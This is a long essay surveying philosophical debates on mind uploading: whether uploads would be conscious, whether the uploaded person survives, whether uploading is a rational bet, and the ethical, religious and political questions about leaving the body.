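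In *Mind uploading*, a reply to Chalmers published in the same book, Pigliucci (2014) argues that people who expect conscious uploads confuse simulating a process with carrying it out. A computer model of photosynthesis, for example, makes no sugar. He says that whether silicon neurons could do the work of living ones is "an exclusively empirical question". Real neurons grow, form synapses and respond to chemicals, and not just any material can do that. In his account for the IEET, Danaher finds Pigliucci's attack on the computational theory of mind weak but agrees that nobody knows which details a copy must include. Engineers can build an artificial heart because anyone can check from outside whether it pumps blood, but no such check exists for consciousness.

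### Replies to the biological view

In a commentary published with Seth's argument, the philosopher Leonard Dung reduced it to two claims and a conclusion. The claims are that only living systems can have a certain feature and that consciousness requires that feature, and the conclusion is that only living systems can be conscious. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a review of the debate, reports that several commentators attacked the second claim. Matthias Michel observes that sponges, bacteria and yeast also regulate themselves in the way Seth's theory describes, and that people under general anaesthesia keep breathing and digesting. Stephen Fleming and Nicholas Shea ask for evidence that any of Seth's features appears only when consciousness does.

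These replies show that being alive is not enough for consciousness, which Seth accepts, but they don't show that life is unnecessary for it. Fire needs oxygen, even though most oxygen is not burning anything. We know this because people have removed the oxygen, kept everything else the same, and watched flames go out. Nobody has done the equivalent experiment on a mind, removing life while keeping the mind's organisation the same.

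Other commentators doubt that only living things can have these features. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that a robot could maintain itself. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, notes that engineers already build chips with continuous, finely timed activity, and that Hinton proposed mortal computation for industrial use. Biological naturalists must then either accept that some machines will soon count as alive or keep switching to features that machines still lack.

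Kleiner proposes defining biological naturalism as the claim that no single formal description fits every conscious organism. This would rule out conscious uploads, since engineers would build each one from a formal description, but it gives researchers no positive feature to look for. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on which substrates can support consciousness.

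Even Seth's allies disagree with him about which feature of life matters for consciousness. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's conclusion but rejects the theory that organisms act mainly to make their sensations predictable. A male funnel-web spider can spend decades in his den, where little surprises him, but he must leave it to mate. A coral that releases its eggs and sperm at the right moment will never sense whether it succeeded. Godfrey-Smith concludes that perception serves action, rather than the other way round. If he is right, biological naturalism loses the link between self-maintenance and experience that Seth used to explain why life matters.

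Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) raise a problem for functionalists too. They imagine a device that replays recorded activity into a person's brain. In one case the replay leaves the activity exactly as it would have been anyway, but the brain can no longer respond differently to a different stimulus. This damages the computation as usually defined, because the definition includes what the system would have done with other inputs. A functionalist must then say either that experience depends on things the neurons never do, or that computation in this sense isn't what produces it.

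### Where the two sides part

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel (2026) sorts biological naturalists into two camps. The first holds that ordinary computers will always lack some ability that consciousness requires, while the second holds that a computer could match every ability of a conscious animal and still feel nothing. He places Godfrey-Smith in the first camp and Searle in the second.

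Engineers could test the claim that abilities depend on living tissue. The claim would gain support if emulations of frogs, and then of people, kept failing in ways that better data did not fix. It would fail, at least for human abilities, if an emulation of Dave could do everything Dave could.

The two sides would then disagree only about whether experience can disappear while everything the mind does stays the same. Chalmers's argument that experience would not fade assumes it cannot, and Searle and Block see no reason to accept that assumption. Schwitzgebel gives two reasons for leaning towards the functionalist side. If sophisticated aliens have evolved in many different materials, it would be a strange coincidence if ours were among the few that support experience. And if consciousness can vanish without affecting learning, planning or conversation, then it plays no important part in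 them, which is hard to believe. He thinks these reasons put the burden of proof on biological naturalists, but he does not rule their view out.

Observing Dave would not settle the matter, because both sides predict the same behaviour from him. Chalmers expects most people to accept uploads once they have friends and relatives who live with partial replacements and act normally. He is probably right, but their acceptance would not be evidence, because the devices preserve the behaviour that convinces them.

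Real copies would also be imperfect, and Chalmers's argument strictly covers only perfect ones. Seth says that if the new system behaves differently, we need not suppose that its consciousness has survived. That is true, but a small difference is a poor reason to think consciousness has gone. Coffee, fever and age all change how a person's neurons fire, and the person remains conscious.

### BioDave and DigiDave

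Even a conscious upload might not be the person who was uploaded. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule, with the same organisation and the same kind of experience. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers still dies. Having the same organisation therefore does not make two beings the same person.

Now suppose that technicians scan Dave without harming him and start the upload. BioDave gets up from the scanner, and DigiDave wakes in the computer. BioDave will think of himself as the original, and most people would agree that the house and the marriage are still his. Chalmers turns this into an argument against uploading of the destructive kind:

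1. When the scan leaves the brain intact, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain either.
3. So when the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave is not Dave, and Dave is dead.

Pigliucci gives the same argument and calls destructive uploading suicide, or murder if someone else does it. The philosopher Susan Schneider also called it suicide in Nautilus' *Would You Have Any Cosmetic Neurology Done*. She and Joseph Corabi argue that a concrete thing, such as a table or a person, moves from one place to another by passing through the places in between. An uploaded person would instead disappear from a skull and appear in a data centre, with only data travelling between the two. Technicians could also send the same data to two data centres, and one person cannot be in both.

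How far the argument succeeds depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On biological theories, a person is a living organism and lasts as long as the organism does, so the argument is sound. On psychological theories, a person lasts as long as their memories, intentions and character continue through the right kind of cause. The narrow version of these theories requires the same continuing brain, or whatever hardware the brain gradually turns into, while the wide version accepts any reliable cause, including a scan.

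Under the philosopher Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, a conclusion about the harmless scan does not carry over to the destructive one. Dave is whichever later being continues him most closely. While BioDave exists, that is BioDave. If the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave has no rival and is Dave. The theory fits common reactions to both cases, but its drawback is that DigiDave could be the same in every respect in both, and whether he was Dave would still depend on whether BioDave was alive somewhere else.

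### Is identity what matters?

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which he called relation R, and not identity. He imagined surgeons who divide a brain and move each half into a new body, where it works well. If only one half had survived, we would say that the person had. When both survive, the person cannot be identical to both, because they are two different people, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. Strictly, then, the original person no longer exists. But each half has the same relation to the original as a lone surviving half would, so it is hard to see the outcome as being as bad as death.

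Someone who accepts this can grant that DigiDave is not Dave and still choose to upload. Michael Cerullo goes further in *Uploading and Branching Identity* (2015), arguing that a person's consciousness would continue in both the brain and the upload. In *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism* (2025), Weber responds to the objection that many copies make survival impossible. He argues that critics have not shown that optimists must accept that one person could become several distinct people, and that this is plausible anyway.

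Danaher objects that the scanner case is not a real division, because BioDave is Dave under a new name. That would undermine the claim that BioDave and DigiDave have equal rights to be called Dave. But Parfit's view requires only that DigiDave continue Dave's psychology, which he does whatever we call the man in the scanner.

The case is harder from BioDave's point of view. Suppose he learns, an hour after the scan, that his heart has been damaged and he will die within days, while DigiDave is doing well. Few people would find this as good as living on. Parfit held that it is about as good as ordinary survival, and that people's horror at it is a mistake. He compared it to taking a sleeping pill that erases the memory of the preceding hour. The person who takes the pill loses that hour, but nobody thinks they die.

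*Personal Identity and Uploading* (Walker, 2011) offers cases meant to weaken people's attachment to their present bodies. In one, you will have a stroke tonight that destroys much of your memory and intelligence. Aliens can make a perfect replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one of the two bodies may live. Most people Walker asked preferred that the replica survive. He compares the choice to one between a play in Shakespeare's handwriting with its last pages missing and an assistant's complete copy, where the handwriting is valuable but the play matters more.

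Choosing the replica may show only that people care about their families or their unfinished work. Walker therefore stipulates that the person chooses selfishly and would rather live on with brain damage than die. But it is less clear that people would choose the replica if they acted only from self-interest.

In Walker's other case, we discover that machines have replaced every sleeping human body with an exact replica each night since prehistory, to protect us from radiation. He expects that most of us would conclude that we have lived for years, not that we were born this morning. This is a better argument because it removes the fear of an untried procedure. But people who made the discovery would have no choice but to carry on as before, so their behaviour would be weak evidence that they were right.

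### Does it matter how fast the change happens?

The strongest argument that a person would survive being uploaded again relies on gradual replacement. Suppose technicians replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with silicon each month for 100 months. Any single month's work seems very unlikely to turn him into someone else. If he is the same person after each month as he was the month before, then the wholly silicon Dave at the end is still Dave.

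A critic can object that survival comes in degrees and that the surgery kills Dave a little at a time, just as removing sand grain by grain eventually destroys a heap, though no single removal seems to. Chalmers answers that brains replace their matter over the years anyway, so the same reasoning would imply that ordinary life is slowly killing us. He also argues that a single unbroken stream of consciousness is an extremely strong reason to think that one person has lived through the whole process.

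An unbroken stream of consciousness may be sufficient for survival, but it is not necessary. *Killed by Bad Philosophy* describes an operation for brain aneurysms in which surgeons cool the brain until all patterned activity between its neurons stops, for up to an hour. Patients wake up, and nobody says that a new person has replaced them. But their brains stay in place, so the operation does not show that someone could survive a move to a computer.

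Chalmers then speeds up the replacement. If Dave survives a change that takes years, he should survive one that takes hours, then minutes, then seconds, until technicians replace the whole brain at once. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene (2016) use this reasoning to argue that either gradual replacement and scanning both preserve the person or neither does. They start by replacing 1,000 neurons a second, which would take about 1,000 days for the whole brain, and then increase the rate. Anyone who says Dave survives at some speeds but not others must name a cut-off or accept partial survival, and Wiley and Koene find both implausible.

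In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber (2025) defends a distinction between gradual and instant replacement. A tree that replaces its cells over the years is the same tree, but if all its cells were swapped at once, the result would be a new tree. He explains this by immanent causation, in which a thing's own earlier state brings about its later state. A perfect reconstruction of a crumbled Michelangelo statue would be a replica, because the old statue did not bring about the new one in this way.

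He illustrates the idea with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become one of the old parts. Replacing one part per unit of time keeps 97 percent of the object old at any moment. Replacing five per unit keeps 85 percent old, and replacing ten keeps 70 percent. Replacing all the parts at once leaves no old ones to produce the object's next state. On the narrow psychological theory, Dave therefore survives gradual replacement, which leaves him with one brain that slowly changes its material. He does not survive instant replacement or scanning, each of which leaves a second brain in place of the first.

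Weber accepts that there will be borderline cases, as with trees and heaps. The harder question is how long a silicon neuron must be in place before it counts as an old part. If it must work alongside its neighbours for weeks, only very slow uploading is safe. If one exchange of signals is enough, replacing the neurons over a few minutes might be safe, and Weber's view comes close to the one he rejects.

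His view would also take away much of the appeal of being software. Engineers move software between machines by copying it, and he thinks a person would not survive copying. If a gradually uploaded Dave moved to a new data centre, he would die and a replica would take his place. To survive, he would have to stay on his original hardware and replace it part by part, and a backup could not save him from a fire.

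This table assumes that uploads are conscious and shows what each theory implies for Dave.

| Theory | Gradual replacement | Scan that destroys the brain | Scan that spares the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | survives while the rest of his body lives | dies | is BioDave |
| Narrow psychological | survives | dies | is BioDave |
| Wide psychological | survives | survives | has two equal candidates |
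| Closest continuer | survives | survives as DigiDave | is BioDave |
| Branching | survives | survives | survives as both |
| Parfit | keeps what matters | keeps what matters | keeps what matters, twice |

### What philosophers think

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 54 percent of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation dies, and 27 percent towards the view that the person survives. The wording leaves open whether the replacement is gradual. It also combines Chalmers's two questions, since a philosopher could answer "death" because the emulation would feel nothing or because it would be someone else.

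Parfit's teletransportation case helps to separate worries about identity from worries about computers. A machine on Earth records and destroys your body, and another on Mars builds an exact living copy. The copy is flesh and blood, so doubts about silicon do not arise. In the same survey, 40 percent chose death for teletransportation and 35 percent chose survival, while 54 percent chose death for uploading. This suggests that worries about identity account for more of the pessimism about uploading than worries about computers do.

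Philosophers' answers depend on their theories of personal identity. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, 67 percent of philosophers who favoured a psychological theory thought a person would survive teletransportation, compared with 12 percent of those who favoured a biological one.

### Is uploading an irrational bet?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) that people can rationally refuse uploading without settling these questions. His argument resembles Pascal's wager, which holds that betting on God is rational even for someone who doubts that God exists. Agar claims only that there is a real chance Searle is right, in which case an upload has no thoughts or feelings, and a person whose brain the scan destroyed has died. He adds that by the time uploading works, medicine will probably have made biological life much longer and healthier, so it would be irrational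 to risk death for the modest gain that uploading would offer.

Let *p* be the chance that the upload is both conscious and you. Let *B* be the value of the life you would have without uploading, and *U* the value of a successful uploaded life. If death counts as zero, uploading is the better bet when

$$pU > B, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{B}{U}$$

The figures below are invented, and they count every good year equally.

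| Situation | Years left without uploading | Years if uploading works | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, with excellent medicine | 100 | 150 | 67% |
| Healthy, and expecting a very long uploaded life | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |
| Dying | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Agar's argument fits the top row. The philosopher Neil Levy replied that people reasonably accept small risks of death for small benefits, for example by driving to a restaurant, so the possibility of death does not by itself make uploading irrational. He also put the chance of failure lower than Agar did. Agar answered in 2012 that Levy underestimated the chance of failure and overestimated the benefits.

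Levy is right about small risks, but this one does not look small. The chance that the upload is conscious must be multiplied by the chance that, if conscious, it is you. Someone who put these at 70 and 50 percent would estimate a 35 percent chance of success. By the formula, that would justify uploading in the middle row, despite a 65 percent chance of death. A healthy person who declined would not be making a mistake, because rationality does not require anyone to risk sixty good years for a less than even chance of a thousand.

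The bottom row is different because a dying person has almost nothing to lose, so even someone who sympathises with Searle could consistently choose a scan at the very end. Agar's argument gives healthy people a good reason to wait, but it doesn't give everyone a reason to refuse for ever. Waiting will improve only the technical odds, because early uploads will say that they are conscious and that they are who they remember being, whichever theory is true.

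Gradual replacement seems the safest choice, and both Chalmers and Weber would prefer it. Chalmers is reasonably confident that he would survive it, but would hesitate before a destructive scan. Gradual replacement still involves Agar's bet, since a silicon Dave might feel nothing. It is also the method that engineers are furthest from achieving.

People who arrange to have their brains preserved must decide about uploading sooner, because they can leave instructions now. Chalmers compares reviving a preserved brain to waking someone from a long coma, which raises fewer doubts about identity than building an upload from the brain. A cautious person could therefore ask to stay preserved until revival is possible, and to be destructively scanned only if revival proves impossible. That could mean a much longer wait, since biostasis practitioners expect emulation to arrive first.

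## Would leaving the body be desirable, and who would decide?

Even someone sure of surviving an upload would need a reason to want one. The argument from competition appeals to the fear of being left behind, but many transhumanists argue more hopefully that greater powers would make life better, a case Nick Bostrom has made most carefully. This is a good argument for living longer and thinking better, but a much weaker one for giving up the body.

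### The case for becoming posthuman

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, considers three capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking, and feeling. A person could become posthuman if technology raised any one of them far enough. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be good for most people now alive to become posthuman. He leaves feasibility, cost, risk and the effects on society to others.

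He starts from what people already value. They fit air bags in cars because they want to stay alive, and they pay for schools and music lessons because they want to understand and enjoy more. He thinks that if such gains are worth having up to the best human level, it would be odd for their value to stop exactly there. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, lakes and forests stretching to the horizon. Even before anyone had explored that land, the tribe could reasonably expect to find something valuable there.

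He relies on the very old as the people best placed to judge long life. When researchers asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 whether they would accept a shorter life in exchange for excellent health, about 41 percent would not give up any time, and another 28 percent would give up at most one month in twelve. Younger people who say they would not want to reach 90 may be making the same mistake as able-bodied people who say they would rather die than be paraplegic, since most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living.

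Ageing and death also cut short a person's development. The happy posthuman who narrates Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2007) complains that the biological body "wears out too soon". Elsewhere Bostrom wonders what Beethoven or Goethe might have become with a few more centuries of good health, though he allows that they might have grown rigid and grumpy.

The evidence is weaker for powers that nobody has yet. People who reach 90 can describe old age, but nobody can describe having a mind far beyond any human's. Bostrom observes that gifted musicians seem keener to improve than other people, which suggests that greater ability stays rewarding even at high levels. He concedes in a footnote that they may be gifted because they were keen to begin with. He also accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched. That is a reason to start with changes that people can reverse, and a scan that destroys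 the brain cannot be reversed.

None of the three capacities obviously requires leaving biology. The posthuman in Bostrom's story has just turned 170, still listens to music, and plays a game that combines dance, humour and virtual reality. Bostrom thinks such a person would most clearly remain the same person if the changes were gradual and freely chosen at each step, preserved old memories and relationships, and left old abilities usable. A destructive scan is not gradual, and an upload could keep the ability to dance only if someone gave it a good robotic or simulated body.

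### What would a person leave behind?

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles opened *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with her reaction to Moravec's brain surgeon, whose operation struck her as a nightmare. She traced the idea behind it to the 1940s, when Claude Shannon defined information without reference to meaning or material, which let engineers measure what a telephone line could carry. Other researchers then began to describe living things, and eventually people, as patterns that could move unchanged from one material to another. Hayles objected that information always exists in some medium, which affects what the information can do. She wanted people to use intelligent machines while accepting that human life is finite and embodied.

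An advocate of uploading can agree that information needs a medium, since a data centre is as material as a brain. The science writer Sonia Shah (2026) similarly points out in *The Divine Human* that AI depends on water, energy and minerals, and so has not escaped the living world. The important question is how much is lost in a change of medium. A novel loses little in a new typeface, but a dance loses a good deal when someone writes it down as a score. Hayles's history is not enough to settle whether a person is more like the novel or the dance.

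Her warning is more useful as advice about what engineers might overlook. Someone who thinks of a person as a pattern will try to save memories and beliefs, but may treat appetite, tiredness and posture as incidental. Shah describes how much those contribute. A brain turns the smell of rain and the sound of a passing car into awareness that guides hundreds of muscles, and it forms bonds with people nearby. Emulation researchers partly acknowledge this by listing hormones among the inputs an emulated brain would need.

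Nicholas Agar's wager against uploading concerned the risk of death, but he also doubts that success would be worth having. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he argued that people value many activities at a human scale. A motorcycle covers 42 kilometres faster than any marathon runner, but spectators care about the runner because they know what running feels like and can imagine that effort carried further. Radical enhancement, unlike moderate enhancement, would put such achievements beyond our imagination.

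Bostrom replies that greater powers need not spoil simple pleasures, since someone who has learned to love Schoenberg can still enjoy a folk song, and that posthumans could set themselves harder challenges. This answers the charge that posthuman lives would be empty. But Agar can accept that and still say that a person who loves human-scale things has a reason to keep them, much as a happily married person has no reason to swap their spouse for an equally lovable stranger. Bostrom allows something close to this in his example of Mr Bloggs, for whom becoming posthuman might be bad overall because he is deeply committed to a wife who wants him to stay human.

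In *Better Humans?* (2013), the philosopher Michael Hauskeller argued that a person can become better at something, such as arithmetic or running, but that nobody knows what would make someone a better human in general. A good knife is one that cuts well, but people have no agreed purpose of that sort. Bostrom also doubts that humans have a well-defined function, but he concludes that nothing obliges them to stay as they are. Both inferences are sound, because without a general standard for a better human, people have no special obligation to stay biological or to become posthuman.

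### Death, dignity and equality

Some critics defend the limits that transhumanists want to remove. In the essay *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001), the bioethicist Leon Kass argued that knowing we will die makes us take life seriously. He also argued that without death there would be less beauty, love and virtue, partly because people who could not die could not nobly risk their lives.

An example that Bostrom uses for another purpose counts against most of Kass's argument. A man on death row has one day to live, and an unexpected pardon gives him forty years, which multiplies his remaining life by 14,610. Nobody would expect those forty years to be less serious or less loving than the one day. Kass could answer that forty years is still finite, but so is the life of any upload, since hardware breaks and owners go bankrupt. His point about courage is stronger. An upload with a recent backup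 could enter a burning building in a robot body to rescue someone and lose at most the memories formed since the backup, so people would be glad of the rescue but would hardly call it brave.

*In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) counts Kass and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama among the bioconservatives, who generally oppose using technology to change human nature, largely because they think it would undermine human dignity. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama argued that equal rights rest on a human essence that everyone shares, which he called Factor X. He feared that if some people altered that essence, they might claim greater rights than the rest.

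Bostrom answers that human and posthuman dignity are compatible. People already differ widely in strength and intelligence, and a decent society gives them the same rights. That principle is right, but it has been easier to uphold because the differences have so far been small. Thomas Hobbes noted in the seventeenth century that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies, which gives the strong a reason to accept common rules. A mind that ran a thousand times faster and kept copies of itself in several countries would not have that reason. Copying also strains the rule of one person, one vote, because a candidate could make enough copies overnight to win a majority.

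Jürgen Habermas raised a different worry about equality in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). If parents choose a child's genes to suit their own plans, the child may be unable to regard itself as the sole author of its life, and it can never reverse the relationship. This is no objection to an adult who chooses to upload, but it applies strongly to an uploaded person who could edit a copy's motives before switching it on. That person would have more power over the copy than any parent has over a child.

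### Body and soul

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, describes intelligence as part of how God made humans in his image. Catholic teaching treats the person as a unity of body and soul. National Catholic Register's *Ancient and New Wisdom on AI, One Year After ‘Antiqua et Nova’* explains that, on this view, a person understands the world with body and soul together, which differs in kind from processing information, however much a machine processes. *Integral Intelligence*, an essay on the note, says the Vatican also objects to judging a system's intelligence by whether its responses are suitable, regardless of how it produces them. Some religious scholars want the account to draw more on science. One argues in AI and Faith's *Human, Artificial, and Emergent Intelligence* that a theology in which the human person emerges from nature would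 fit current knowledge better.

A later Church text, the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), deals directly with transhumanism. Pope Leo XIV approved it for publication. It holds that the soul gives form to matter by organising it into a living body, so a soul could not simply move from one body to another. The doctrine unexpectedly resembles functionalism in emphasising organisation, but the Commission ties that organisation to a human body and holds that the soul is immortal.

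That argument will persuade only people who accept the doctrine, but several of the Commission's other criticisms do not depend on faith:

- Transhumanists begin from dissatisfaction with the human condition, and the Commission asks whether resentment of real life is a good starting point for progress.
- A person who remodels the body at will comes to own a body instead of being one. The result can be a culture that worships the ideal body and dislikes the real one.
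- Enhancement could split humanity into a superior group and a primitive one that is doomed to die out, and nobody has said who would assign people to each.

The first criticism fits some transhumanists better than others. Moravec, who thought the senses had no future, seems to regard the body as an obstacle. But a patient with ALS who hopes for a cure resents the disease, not the human condition. The Commission itself welcomes medical progress and accepts that the wish to surpass oneself is part of human nature, but it objects when surpassing the human means replacing it.

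Bostrom observes that many religious people already expect a radical transformation after death and believe it will be good for them. The Commission answers that God gives this transformation, that no technique can achieve it, and that it includes the resurrection of the body. Some Christians see less conflict. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a Christian transhumanist reflection on Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* of May 2026, takes up the encyclical's question of what new technologies will do for the least fortunate.

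### Growing without end

Vinge, who expected the singularity, raised one of the strongest objections. He imagined the best possible outcome, in which people could live as long as the universe lasted. A mind that stayed at the same capacity, he wrote, would after a few thousand years look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". To avoid this it would have to grow, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could have, once it had grown great enough and looked back, with the soul it had been at the start. Bostrom concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that a very long life would become static or repetitive unless mental growth continued.

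Vinge argued that a mind of fixed size would eventually become a repeating loop, but he left out forgetting. If a person took in 10 bits every second, their brain would fill up in about three years by the lowest estimate of its storage and in about 1.3 million years by the highest. People of eighty still learn new things, so if the true figure is anywhere near the low end, they must be forgetting almost everything. A mind of fixed size can therefore avoid the loop by forgetting its past. But after ten thousand years, a person may remember nothing of who they were when they chose to live that long.

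The philosopher Walter Glannon argued on similar grounds that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable, because memories and plans could not unify it as the life of one person. Bostrom replies that some projects take centuries, that better memory would remove much of the problem, and that Glannon's reasoning would imply that it is undesirable for small children to grow up, since adults remember almost nothing of being two.

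The comparison with children weakens Glannon's argument, but it only partly resolves Vinge's difficulty. A two-year-old has no considered view about what kind of person to become, whereas an adult may have a marriage, a faith or a cause, and may want whoever wakes up in the year 12,000 to still care about it. The two would be linked only by a chain of small steps, in which a person of sixty feels close to the one who will be seventy, and so on. That may satisfy someone who simply wants to keep going, but it offers much less to someone who wants a particular project or love to last.

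Very long biological lives raise this difficulty too. Hauskeller has argued that keeping the body young would not keep the mind young, because people accumulate experience and can encounter something for the first time only once. Uploaded people would face the problem sooner, since engineers can enlarge a program more easily than a brain, and a mind running a thousand times faster would experience ten thousand years in ten calendar years.

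### A right to change and a right to stay

If reasonable people disagree about this, an obvious answer is to let each person choose. In 1993 the philosopher Max More defined "morphological freedom" as the ability to alter one's bodily form at will. His list of means included uploading as well as surgery and genetic engineering (The Daily Omnivore, *Morphological Freedom*, 2013).

Anders Sandberg, who wrote the brain-emulation roadmap with Bostrom, argues in *Morphological Freedom* (2013) that people have a right to change their bodies. He starts from the rights to live and to seek happiness. People can exercise neither unless they are free to act, and they are not free if others control their bodies. Someone whose happiness depends on a bodily change, whether dyed hair or a change of sex, must therefore be free to make it. He describes this as a negative right, meaning that nobody may prevent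 the change or force it on anyone, but nobody has to help with it.

The New Atlantis criticises the idea as an attempt to push modern liberalism to its extreme. Sandberg's best defence is that the same right protects people who want to stay as they are. He imagines an official in a national health service who notices that disabled people cost money and that treatments now exist. Many patients would welcome a cure, but others have built their lives and self-image around their bodies and would see compulsory treatment as an attack on their dignity. Banning forced treatment would not be enough, because the official could still denounce those who refused as irresponsible. Sandberg therefore wants the law and public ethics to protect the right to have a different body.

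Sandberg sees disabled people as natural allies, since the disability movement has long defended the right to decide about one's own body. But in the mailing-list message *Re: Morphological Freedom* (2001), he admitted that some transhumanists had angered disabled people by not accepting a right to remain disabled. He reports two further criticisms in *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*. Gregor Wolbring, a scholar of disability, argues that a purely negative right favours the most able, who tend to set the standard for everyone and need not help those who fall behind it. Dale Carrico argues that consent means little without trustworthy information, health care and a guaranteed income. Sandberg regards this mainly as the familiar dispute between liberals and social democrats over who should pay.

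The dispute matters more for uploading than he suggests. A living person whom others leave alone can usually find food and survive. An uploaded person needs someone to supply electricity and working hardware at every moment, so a right to be left alone would not be enough to keep them running. The philosopher Patrick Hopkins, whom Sandberg discusses, considers basing the right on autonomy, in which case it would not cover changes that destroy a person's autonomy. Moving into a computer that somebody else could pause, copy or edit might well be such a change.

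A right to leave biology also differs from a duty to do so. Sandberg finds versions of the duty in several writers, including Kurzweil and the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Such a duty requires someone to know the right direction. It would forbid changes in any other direction and make people who hesitate seem to be failing their species. *A Transhumanist Fault Line Around Disability*, a commentary on a 2010 paper of the same name, argues that lacking wings does not make a person unfree. It also argues that society could oblige everyone to enhance only if the change was likely to improve anyone's well-being, whatever their values.

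The history of transhumanism is a reason to take the difference seriously. Shah traces the movement to Victorian thinkers who concluded from Darwin's work that humans could direct their own evolution, with eugenics as one method. This origin doesn't refute transhumanism, and the freedom to change one's own body is nearly the opposite of compulsory sterilisation. Sandberg himself draws on this history, arguing that governments and large organisations have committed the worst abuses of medicine because one bad decision at the centre harms everyone under it, while an individual's mistake mostly harms that individual.

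But even without a legal duty, people could be pressured into leaving the body. Those who declined would be legally free to do so, but could lose their income, their influence and eventually their land to those who accepted. Even in the most benign future Vinge describes, they might have only "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves", while someone else made the decisions.

### Who would own the computers?

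Torres's political critique of July 2026 centres on who would own the computers that ran digital minds, and whether poor people as well as billionaires could merge with a superintelligence. Torres argues that wealthy technologists already live in gated communities and build bunkers, and so would never admit the masses. The article also cites the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff's argument that billionaires want to upload to escape a world they are destroying. It reports that Altman has signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies.

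As a prediction, this is too confident. Companies often prefer a billion customers to a thousand, and Sandberg argues that the price of new technology falls quickly compared with wages. But his examples are things people can buy and keep, whereas an upload would have to pay for computing for as long as it ran. If each of the 4,500 to 9,000 chips that an emulated brain might need cost a dollar an hour, running one person would cost between $39 million and $79 million a year. Costs would have to fall about a thousandfold before most people in rich countries could consider paying, and even then an upload who missed a payment could be shut down.

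Torres also expects uploaded people to have no bodies, to share memories easily and to merge into a hive mind. None of that is inevitable, since an upload could have a robotic or virtual body and might be unable to share memories. If some uploads did merge, the others would face the same kind of pressure as people who had never uploaded.

In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the sociologist James Hughes answers the political objection by arguing for a democratic transhumanism, in which governments regulate enhancements for safety, make them available to everyone and grant citizenship to all persons, human or not. This answers Torres better than falling prices do, because it treats access as something voters can decide, but it depends on voters keeping enough power to do so. Hughes's programme also does not remove a danger of public ownership, since a government that hosted its citizens' minds could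 punish them in ways no prison allows. Uploads would need laws against pausing, copying or editing them without consent, and some way to move to another host.

### What people say they want

Few surveys have asked about uploading itself, but several have asked about its attractions.

| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, reported in 2005 | Would you like to live to 100 or older? | 27% yes |
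| The same survey | Would it be worth it if it took a strict diet, exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress? | 64% yes |
| Students, 2008 | Would you enhance reflexes, memory, wakefulness, language or mathematics? | 35–54% yes, depending on the trait |
| The same survey | Would you enhance your empathy? Your kindness? | 13% and 9% yes |
| Pew Research Center, American adults, 2013 | Would you have treatment to live to 120 or beyond? | 38% yes, 56% no |
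| Pew Research Center, American adults, published 2022 | Would widespread brain chips for faster thinking be good for society? | 13% good idea, 56% bad idea |

The first two answers look inconsistent, since more people wanted to pass 100 when it came with unpleasant conditions. Bostrom suggests that people treat the question without conditions as a game and give the answer that sounds wise, but think harder when the question resembles a real choice. He expects most people would take a pill that reliably kept them young. He may be right, though the second question also shifted the topic from whether people wanted a long life to whether a healthy routine was worth the trouble.

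The student survey is more relevant to leaving the body. The students were much more willing to improve abilities they saw as tools, such as memory, than traits they thought made them who they were. Sandberg summarises their attitude as wanting to be who they are, but better at it. That supports longer lives and sharper minds more than Vinge's endless growth, which might leave little of the original character.

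In the same 2022 Pew survey, about three-quarters of Americans favoured brain implants that would help paralysed people move, so most objected to a particular use and not to electrodes in the brain. These answers come from a single country, and familiarity can change them, as it has changed attitudes to many medical procedures. In experiments on attitudes to uploading, published in 2018, Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues found that people who knew more science fiction approved of it more, while people who cared strongly about purity condemned it. People's views may therefore depend as much on temperament and reading as on the arguments, which is another reason not to let either side choose for the other.
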